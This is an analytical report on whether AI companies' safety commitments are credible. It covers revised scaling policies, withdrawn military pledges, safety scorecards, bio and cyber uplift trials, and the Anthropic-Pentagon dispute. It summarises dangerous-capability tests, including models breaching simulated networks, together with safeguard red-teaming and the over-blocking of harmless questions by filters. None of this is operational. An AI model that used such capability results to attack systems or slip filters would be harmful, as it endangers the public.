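The gap between what Anthropic recommends to developers and what it promises to do itself is widest for new kinds of biological weapon. If a model could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to design a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that developers make it hard for even well-funded teams to get around the filters or steal the weights. This would probably mean security at around level 4 of a five-level scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic itself promises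 only to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the threat, though it may well do more.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses while others carry on carelessly, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose influence over policy and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

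The Future of Life Institute's reviewers call such changes a "moving goalpost" and argue that they have undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute wants Anthropic to restore the pledge. Anthropic is right that a lone pause stops only one company, but it is uncertain what the others would do. If a famous company halted its work, it might alarm governments into acting, whereas a company that stays in the race puts pressure on everyone else. Much of Anthropic's reasoning is the "better us than them" argument, and one can accept it while recognizing that the promise has changed.

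Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has to match them. It promises no delay if rivals are close behind and one of them is careless, or if it can't tell whether that is the case. But companies gain most by cutting corners in a close race, so the old promise was most valuable in the situations the new one leaves out.

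Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change but expects it to upset some people. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that it was "easy to get the impression" that the company was committing itself in a way it could not later undo. The warning is a good answer to the charge of betrayal, at least from people who had read it. But it also makes the stated reason for the change less convincing, because if the old policy already allowed for careless rivals, Anthropic could have kept the general rule and used the exception when it needed to.

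The rewrite also added obligations. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway to justify going ahead, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the trust. A later version, in April, gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In the July version, Anthropic promised the fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance, but it also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version.

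Anthropic has since held back a model without any clear obligation to do so. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that in November the company postponed its next model to develop new protections. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The delay is better evidence than a promise, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would act against its financial interest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, so a company that cared only about its share price would have been glad to make the same announcement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold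 a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's current policy mostly leaves that choice to the company.

### What OpenAI requires of itself and what it requests

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, a Preparedness team would study the risks and report to a Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped that rule and said it might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

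The change was smaller than it sounds. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and OpenAI still says it needs adequate safeguards before releasing a model with "High" abilities. Before using the exception for rivals, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's system exists. It may then lower its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are. Anthropic does not require its safeguards to stay stronger than a careless rival's. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met its conditions, and two companies that each promised to stay slightly safer than the other's worst release could still both become less safe.

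Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, examined the new text clause by clause. They borrowed a method from the study of how objects shape behaviour, in which a speed bump discourages fast driving and a locked gate refuses entry. They sorted clauses by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action. They did this for the three parties with power over releases: the chief executive or a delegate, the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the risks that OpenAI prioritises with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

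They found requests but no demands. OpenAI asks for systematic testing in only three of the 24 categories, and only for some risks within them. It wants tests for help with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only research on nuclear and radiological weapons. It requests neither tests nor research for autonomous weapons or powerful explosives. The chief executive appoints the advisory group, can reject its recommendations and can decide without it. The only clause they rated as an outright refusal protects the chief executive by denying the group "the ability to 'filibuster'". The board may reverse a decision, but they also rated this as a request because nothing compels the board to act.

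Some of this is too harsh. Coggins and colleagues count OpenAI's removal of the "medium" label as encouragement to release models with medium abilities, although the earlier framework also allowed such releases. They emphasise that the framework is only a PDF file, but so is every other voluntary framework, so this criticism doesn't help distinguish the better ones. They also say that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helps lead the board's safety committee, citing an announcement from May 2024, but OpenAI took him off the committee that September. They acknowledge that they examined only one company's framework.

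The study is most useful on who can overrule whom. At OpenAI, one person can reject the safety experts' advice, and the main check is a board that must choose to intervene. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee. A blogger's review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, reaches a similar view of OpenAI's text. It welcomes the clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together, but observes that OpenAI rarely says how sure it must be that a safeguard works, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

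In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Those laws may turn some requests into obligations, but they have not removed the chief executive's power over the advisory group. In July, the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI to give up that power.

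### Promises about military work that companies withdrew

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January, the company published a new version that still banned using its models to develop or use weapons but no longer mentioned the military. It said the rewrite was meant to make the rules clearer. The public learned of the removal two days later from a reporter at The Intercept, who had compared the texts. OpenAI then said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with a Pentagon research agency. By the end of the year, it had agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

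Google's pledge lasted longer. In 2018, thousands of its employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded with AI principles that listed things it would not build, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a post at the time that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The new principles call for appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

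The two companies gave different reasons, but both replaced a rule that outsiders could check with one they mostly can't. A Google contract to build a weapon would have clearly broken the company's pledge in 2020, but in 2026 people could dispute whether it broke the rules, because they could disagree about what oversight is appropriate. Neither company had promised never to change its rules, and Google had said in 2018 that it was willing to adapt as it learned. But the employees who stayed because of the pledge, and the customers who chose Google for it, had no say in the change.

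The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta with OpenAI and Google among the companies that once banned military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Their promises about military customers therefore lasted a few years at best once those customers became attractive. That record is relevant to whether the remaining limits, such as Anthropic's on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, can be relied on.

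### Attempts to score the companies

Individual cases are easy to pick selectively, so several groups have tried to score companies systematically. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues looked at 16 companies that had made commitments to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The eight commitments included testing models for biological and cyber dangers, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what the models can do. The researchers turned these into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

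The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the commitment that matters most if a thief could strip out the safeguards. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

A zero in this study means that a company disclosed nothing that earned credit. The company might have excellent security and prefer not to describe it to potential thieves, or it might have very little. Neither the study's method nor the public can distinguish these cases, so Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify. OpenAI's high score likewise shows that it documents its practices well, not that its practices are the safest.

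The *AI Safety Index* is broader and relies more on judgment. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey of the companies, and grouped it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and did not publish the individual ones.

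| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades make the differences between companies look sharper than the scores do. OpenAI fell from C+ to C since the previous edition, but it missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by only 0.02. A slightly higher mark from one of the seven graders would have closed that gap. The difference between the top three and the bottom three is far too large to explain this way. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- for their frameworks even though neither has published one. The institute says that their ratings mainly reflect Chinese regulation.

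A further problem is that a company can have good reasons to do badly on some of the indicators. One is whether it answered the institute's own survey, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the panel share its concerns. Other critics have similar conflicts of interest, and this one gives readers a reason to look past the overall grade to the evidence the institute publishes for it.

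Mistral, the French developer that came last, objected that the method penalises open models. It told Axios that its customers can see the weights and "build in the specific safety controls their context requires", and that it is a risk in itself for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The point about private decisions is a fair criticism of relying on any closed developer. The point about customer controls holds for a bank that wants to adjust a chatbot, but it is much weaker for weapons, because a person planning an attack will not build in any controls. A developer that can't recall a model after release has more reason to say in advance which abilities would stop it from releasing one. Mistral could publish a framework that does this and still keep its weights open.

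Both exercises mostly measure what companies write down, and they disagree about which company is best. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI instead of ranking companies. The six include court rules for sentencing software and medical device regulation. Rost calls voluntary commitments by leading AI companies the weakest institutional design of the six, although one person made all the ratings.

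### Broken, openly changed, or too vague to break

A company has clearly breached a promise only if the promise was definite. Critics often accuse companies of breaking promises that they have changed, and companies sometimes deny breaking promises that were vague. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework and said that a revised version would follow within three months, but it didn't release one until August. Anthropic has admitted several breaches of its first policy. In an October 2024 review, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had run tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully more dangerous.

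Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, because outsiders would probably never have discovered most of it. Less reassuringly, it then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed safety margin with a looser requirement. Both changes had sensible reasons, since rushed tests are worse and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. But if a company loosens each target it misses, it will eventually meet them all, and that record won't show that it can be relied on.

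Openly changing a promise is more honest than secretly breaking it, but the simple model of promise-keeping shows why it may also be more tempting. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an even chance of discovery, a secret breach that gained the company 2 carried an expected loss of 4.5, so the company kept its promise. If the company amends the promise openly, discovery is certain, but customers and regulators are likely to be more forgiving. If it then loses only 0.2 per period instead of 1, its total loss is 0.2 × 0.9/0.1 = 1.8, which is less than the gain of 2, so it amends the promise. A company that is too honest to break its promises can therefore still be unreliable over several years, because it can change them.

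The timing of a change helps show whether a developer changed its mind or wanted to escape a commitment. When Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it explained its reasons at length. In May 2025, by contrast, it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but the new version excluded all insiders working for a foreign state and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the threats it was concerned with did not depend on a few employees stealing the weights. That may be true, but a change made just before a rule first applies deserves more suspicion than one made years ahead.

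Vague promises are the hardest to assess because no conduct clearly violates them. Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider" pausing even when its policy does not require it to, and it could keep that promise every month without ever pausing. Its goals for future safety work are more useful because they have dates, although it says that they are not hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records Anthropic's goal of building, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at getting past its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The company reported in October 2026 that it had met this goal. Anthropic assessed its own work, but it could have failed, and readers would have known from the deadline when to ask about the result.

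Precise wording can also prove unclear when someone has to apply it. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, partly because every other danger, including weapons, could then develop very quickly. A model can meet the threshold by replacing the company's researchers outright. The company also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. Progress compounds, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

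*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. However, Anthropic's promises of delay and compulsory outside review apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross this threshold. The promise of delay also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but the policy does not define "imminently", so Anthropic could treat that promise as already in force or as months away and comply with the text either way.

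## Checking what is said about danger and about safeguards

A threshold has no effect until somebody measures a model against it, and that is mostly the developer's job. Outsiders can seldom repeat the measurement, but they can ask which of the developer's choices, if made differently, would have changed the result, and whether anyone without a stake in the answer has found the same thing.

### Four ways to test for danger

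A knowledge test is a set of exam questions, for instance about why a laboratory experiment went wrong. An uplift trial gives the same task to people with and without access to the model. In expert review, specialists question the model or grade its work. In a simulated attack, the model tries to break into a computer network that testers have built.

| Method | What it can show | Choices that can move the result |
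|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Whether the model can answer questions that few people can; cheap enough to repeat for every new version | The questions, the pass mark, and how many tries the model gets |
| Uplift trial | Whether real people do better with the model | Who takes part, what the comparison group may use, how much time and training people get, what counts as success |
| Expert review | Errors and dangerous insights that a marking scheme would miss | Which experts, for how long, and whether the developer publishes their disagreements |
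| Simulated attack | Whether the model can carry out a whole operation and not just separate steps | How well defended the network is, what access the model starts with, how many attempts and how much computing it gets |

These choices matter even when everyone is honest. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from a simulated company network on which a complete attack took 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, a tester who tries once will probably report that the model can't do it, while one who tries five times has an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of seeing at least one success. Real attackers can usually try again, at least until a failure alerts somebody, so a developer that makes few attempts will tend to understate the danger. Giving the model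 poor tools or little computing time has the same effect. A developer about to launch a model usually gains from a low estimate, so understatement is the error to look for first.

### The trial behind Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had only the internet, and another group also had Opus 4 with its protections removed. In the system card, the technical document published with the model, Anthropic reported average scores of 25 percent with the internet alone and 63 percent with Opus 4. Biosecurity experts graded the trials, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that performance with the model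 was "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models.

The gap is large, whether measured as 38 percentage points or as a factor of two and a half. But the groups were small, so the margin of error is wide, and producing a good written plan is far short of producing a weapon. A stricter marking scheme could also have given both groups very low scores.

Anthropic turned on the stronger protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed its threshold. Anthropic later explained that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. The protections included measures against a narrow range of weapons-related requests and better security for the model's weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company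 began preparing them when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them.

This way of deciding puts the burden of proof in a sensible place. If a developer had to act only once a trial had proved danger, it would benefit from running small, vague trials that proved nothing. Anthropic has to add protections when a result is unclear, so it has a reason to run better trials. The precaution is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic was willing to act on an inconvenient result, but not strong evidence, because the company still released the model on schedule and had loosened the security standard eight days earlier.

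### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more demanding trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and nobody was allowed to help them. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

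Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most notably growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

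So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a substantial effect, so it does not prove that AI gives novices no uplift. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Most of them evidently underestimated how hard laboratory work is for beginners.

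The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. This deserves attention because sponsorship can bias drug trials. However, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before the participants started, an independent statistician handled the random assignment, and the funders had no authority over the design. These precautions left little room to pick a convenient result afterwards.

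The trial's age is a bigger limitation. Most of the work used models from the first half of 2025, several generations behind those on sale in December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. A developer that cited the result now to justify weaker protections would be relying on evidence about older models.

### Why tests and trials disagree

The results are very different for work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tests from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, often bringing them close to human experts or beyond them. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half, or about 12 percentage points by the uplift formula. All three figures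 are correct, so anyone comparing two studies has to check that both use the same measure.

The obvious explanation for the disagreement is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and observation. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description. Novices may also not know what to ask, and they struggle to notice incorrect answers, which the models often gave in one of the trial's tasks. Experts write most knowledge tests, and they use technical language, so a high score may mean that the model would be useful to an expert.

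Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to the model. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less, which is some evidence against the idea that more practice with the same models would have helped.

Poor manual skill cannot fully explain the gap between tests and laboratory results either. The one exception to the pattern in the computer-based study was a long-form virology test, on which novices scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. This is only one test, but it suggests that the models of that period helped more with short, well-defined questions than with long pieces of work. If so, the gap should narrow as models become better at long projects.

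Which kind of evidence is more useful depends on the threshold. A laboratory trial is the most realistic test of whether a model helps people with basic training. But a trial on novices reveals almost nothing about whether a model could substitute for a rare expert, which is Anthropic's higher threshold, because a trained team could catch the model's mistakes and would already have the practical skills. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and a developer that releases a model every few months can't wait that long. In practice it has to base its decisions on quick tests and use occasional trials to find out how much those tests overestimate the danger.

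### The UK's hardest simulated network

Cyber tests avoid much of this trouble, because real attacks also take place on computers. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest network it had built. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no weak path deliberately included for the model to find.

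GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

Twelve successes in a row are hard to attribute to luck, since a model with a true success rate below about 78 percent on this network would have less than a one in twenty chance of achieving them. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they reveal much less about how the model would do on others. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from tests that the security company Irregular ran on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, well above its predecessor's,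 but it solved none in the most difficult category. Depending on which tests it cited, a developer could truthfully describe the same model as succeeding every time or as unable to solve the hardest problems.

The conditions of AISI's test also favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This was the right way to find out what a thief could do with stolen weights, or how much depends on the safeguards working, but the result does not show what an ordinary customer can do.

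OpenAI already suspected that the Astra models were this capable. Its framework rates a model "Critical" if it can either break into many hardened real-world systems through previously unknown flaws without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before launching the first Astra model, OpenAI said that it could not rule this level out, much as Anthropic had reasoned in May 2025. It then rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical at launch. AISI considers that its result supports the rating. Because the result comes from one simulated network rather than many real systems, it mainly supports the part of the definition about new kinds of attack.

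A rating of Critical also serves as advertising for the model, so confirmation from a body that sells nothing is useful. AISI ran its tests from 10 to 13 November but published its findings about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model, which was rather late for customers. AISI could run the tests only because OpenAI gave it a version without safeguards before the release. Whether inspectors can count on such access depends on their agreements with developers.

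### Judging a safeguard by what it stops and what it costs

Checking a claim about a safeguard requires different questions from checking a claim about danger: who tried to defeat the safeguard, whether the developer published the testers' successes as well as their failures, and how much time and inside knowledge the testers had, since an afternoon of testing on a public website shows very little.

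How often a safeguard blocks legitimate users also matters, since a model that refuses everything would pass any test of whether it blocks weapons requests. If a filter wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless biology questions, and people ask a million of these for every ten dangerous ones, it will stop 10,000 harmless questions in order to catch at most ten dangerous ones. That may still be worthwhile if one of the ten could lead to an epidemic, but it hinders students and researchers, who can't tell how often harmless questions are blocked if the developer publishes only how many dangerous ones it stops. Anthropic aimed its 2025 measures at a narrow set of weapons-related tasks partly to limit how many harmless requests they would block.

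People who download an open-weight model can run it without filters, so the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of the model itself in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from two stages of the model's training and kept the general programming tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

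Moonshot's safeguard doubled the new model's failure rate, from 9.5 percent to 19 percent, but it removed only a sixth of the 57 points that the model would otherwise have gained over the old one. The second figure is more informative about danger, because an attacker cares about what the model can do. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises the company for publishing a rare comparison with and without a safeguard, but points out that 81 percent is still a high score for a model that anyone can download. According to Maier's account of the announcement, the hacking ability came from security-related material mixed into general training, and nobody had set out to teach it. That helps explain why removing the obvious material did not remove the skill.

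Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid advancing what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, because the unrestricted version would have beaten the 85.7 percent scored by DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash model and the released version does not. Ordinary users also seem to have lost little, since K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a general coding test. Defenders who want to probe their own software did lose something, though Moonshot argues that they still benefit from having an open model at all.

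All these numbers came from Moonshot. Once the weights were public in November, outsiders could test the released model without asking permission, which is an advantage of openness. But they can't test the version without the cuts, so Moonshot is still the only source for the size of the reduction.

Outsiders can measure how dangerous the released model remains. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and that neither completed the institute's hardest one. No open-weight model had reached this level before. Moonshot's cut was real, if its figures are right, but it left the model about as capable as one whose less-restricted version Anthropic supplies only to approved users. People Anthropic turns away can now download a similar model, so Anthropic's restriction protects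 the public less than it did in June and probably costs the company more to keep.

### Claims that have to stay secret

Developers cannot publish the evidence for some claims because it would help an attacker. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. A private company lacks much of the secret knowledge it would need to write a realistic test, and it could not publish the test if it had one. Anthropic therefore worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. In August 2025, the company announced that the two had developed a filter to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and that it was 96 percent accurate in early tests.

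The agency knows what a dangerous question looks like and earns nothing from selling Claude, so its involvement makes the claim more credible than Anthropic's word alone. But a single accuracy figure does not show how many of the errors were threats the filter missed and how many were harmless questions it blocked, and the two kinds of error have very different consequences. The public is also relying on the word of two partners who both wanted the project to succeed. A second government laboratory that did not help build the filter could try to defeat it and publish only the overall result.

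On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, were no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They had told the US government before the announcement and consulted it on what to disclose.

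Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them endangered nobody. Being less open about the December findings makes sense if they concern algorithms that people depend on.

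Outsiders can sometimes check a secret attack without learning how it works. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. In principle, a sceptic could instead create a new key and challenge the company to break it, so the company would not have to hand over the code. Attacks that merely speed up code-breaking are harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to make sure that the proof shows the right thing. Either check would reveal which algorithm was weak, so companies could not offer it to the public without giving up part of the secret.

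The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. This is the best evidence that the companies were not exaggerating to impress investors. It is not fully independent, because the companies were working closely with the government on what to disclose, but agencies that protect their own country's networks have good reason not to raise a false alarm. The companies have also acted consistently with their claims by moving their own switch to the new cryptographic standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. That would be expensive to do for show, although US agencies were urging everyone else to hurry as well.

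The reassurance is harder to check than the discovery. The three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but according to The Rupture Brief, the National Security Agency issued its own notice the same day calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements can be true if the weakness is serious but takes time to exploit. The public could not tell whether that was the case, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

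Whether the threat is immediate depends on who else knows about the weaknesses or could soon find them. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their best models, and they acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Nobody outside the companies can confirm how well the findings are protected, and a theft might leave no trace. The companies could at least commit to publishing their methods and the dates of discovery once most systems have switched to the new standards, but their statement includes no such commitment. With that information, cryptographers could judge whether "no immediate threat" was a fair description and how long the companies had waited before telling anyone.

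## Judging limits placed on military customers

A promise about what an army does with a model on a classified network is harder to check than the secret findings that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, which cryptographers may one day be able to verify. Anthropic's terms for the US military prohibit using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could identify a target, decide to attack it and launch the weapon by itself. In early 2026, the government demanded that the company drop both limits and blacklisted it when it refused. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the government acted lawfully, and the litigation produced an unusually detailed account of how such limits work.

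### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, recounts a history that the two sides mostly agreed on. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a version for national security customers supplied through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

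Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon did not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk until March 2026.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December to March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.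 Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger and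 the second treated it as essential to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence.

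Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation is dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced it. Hegseth signed formal determinations on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

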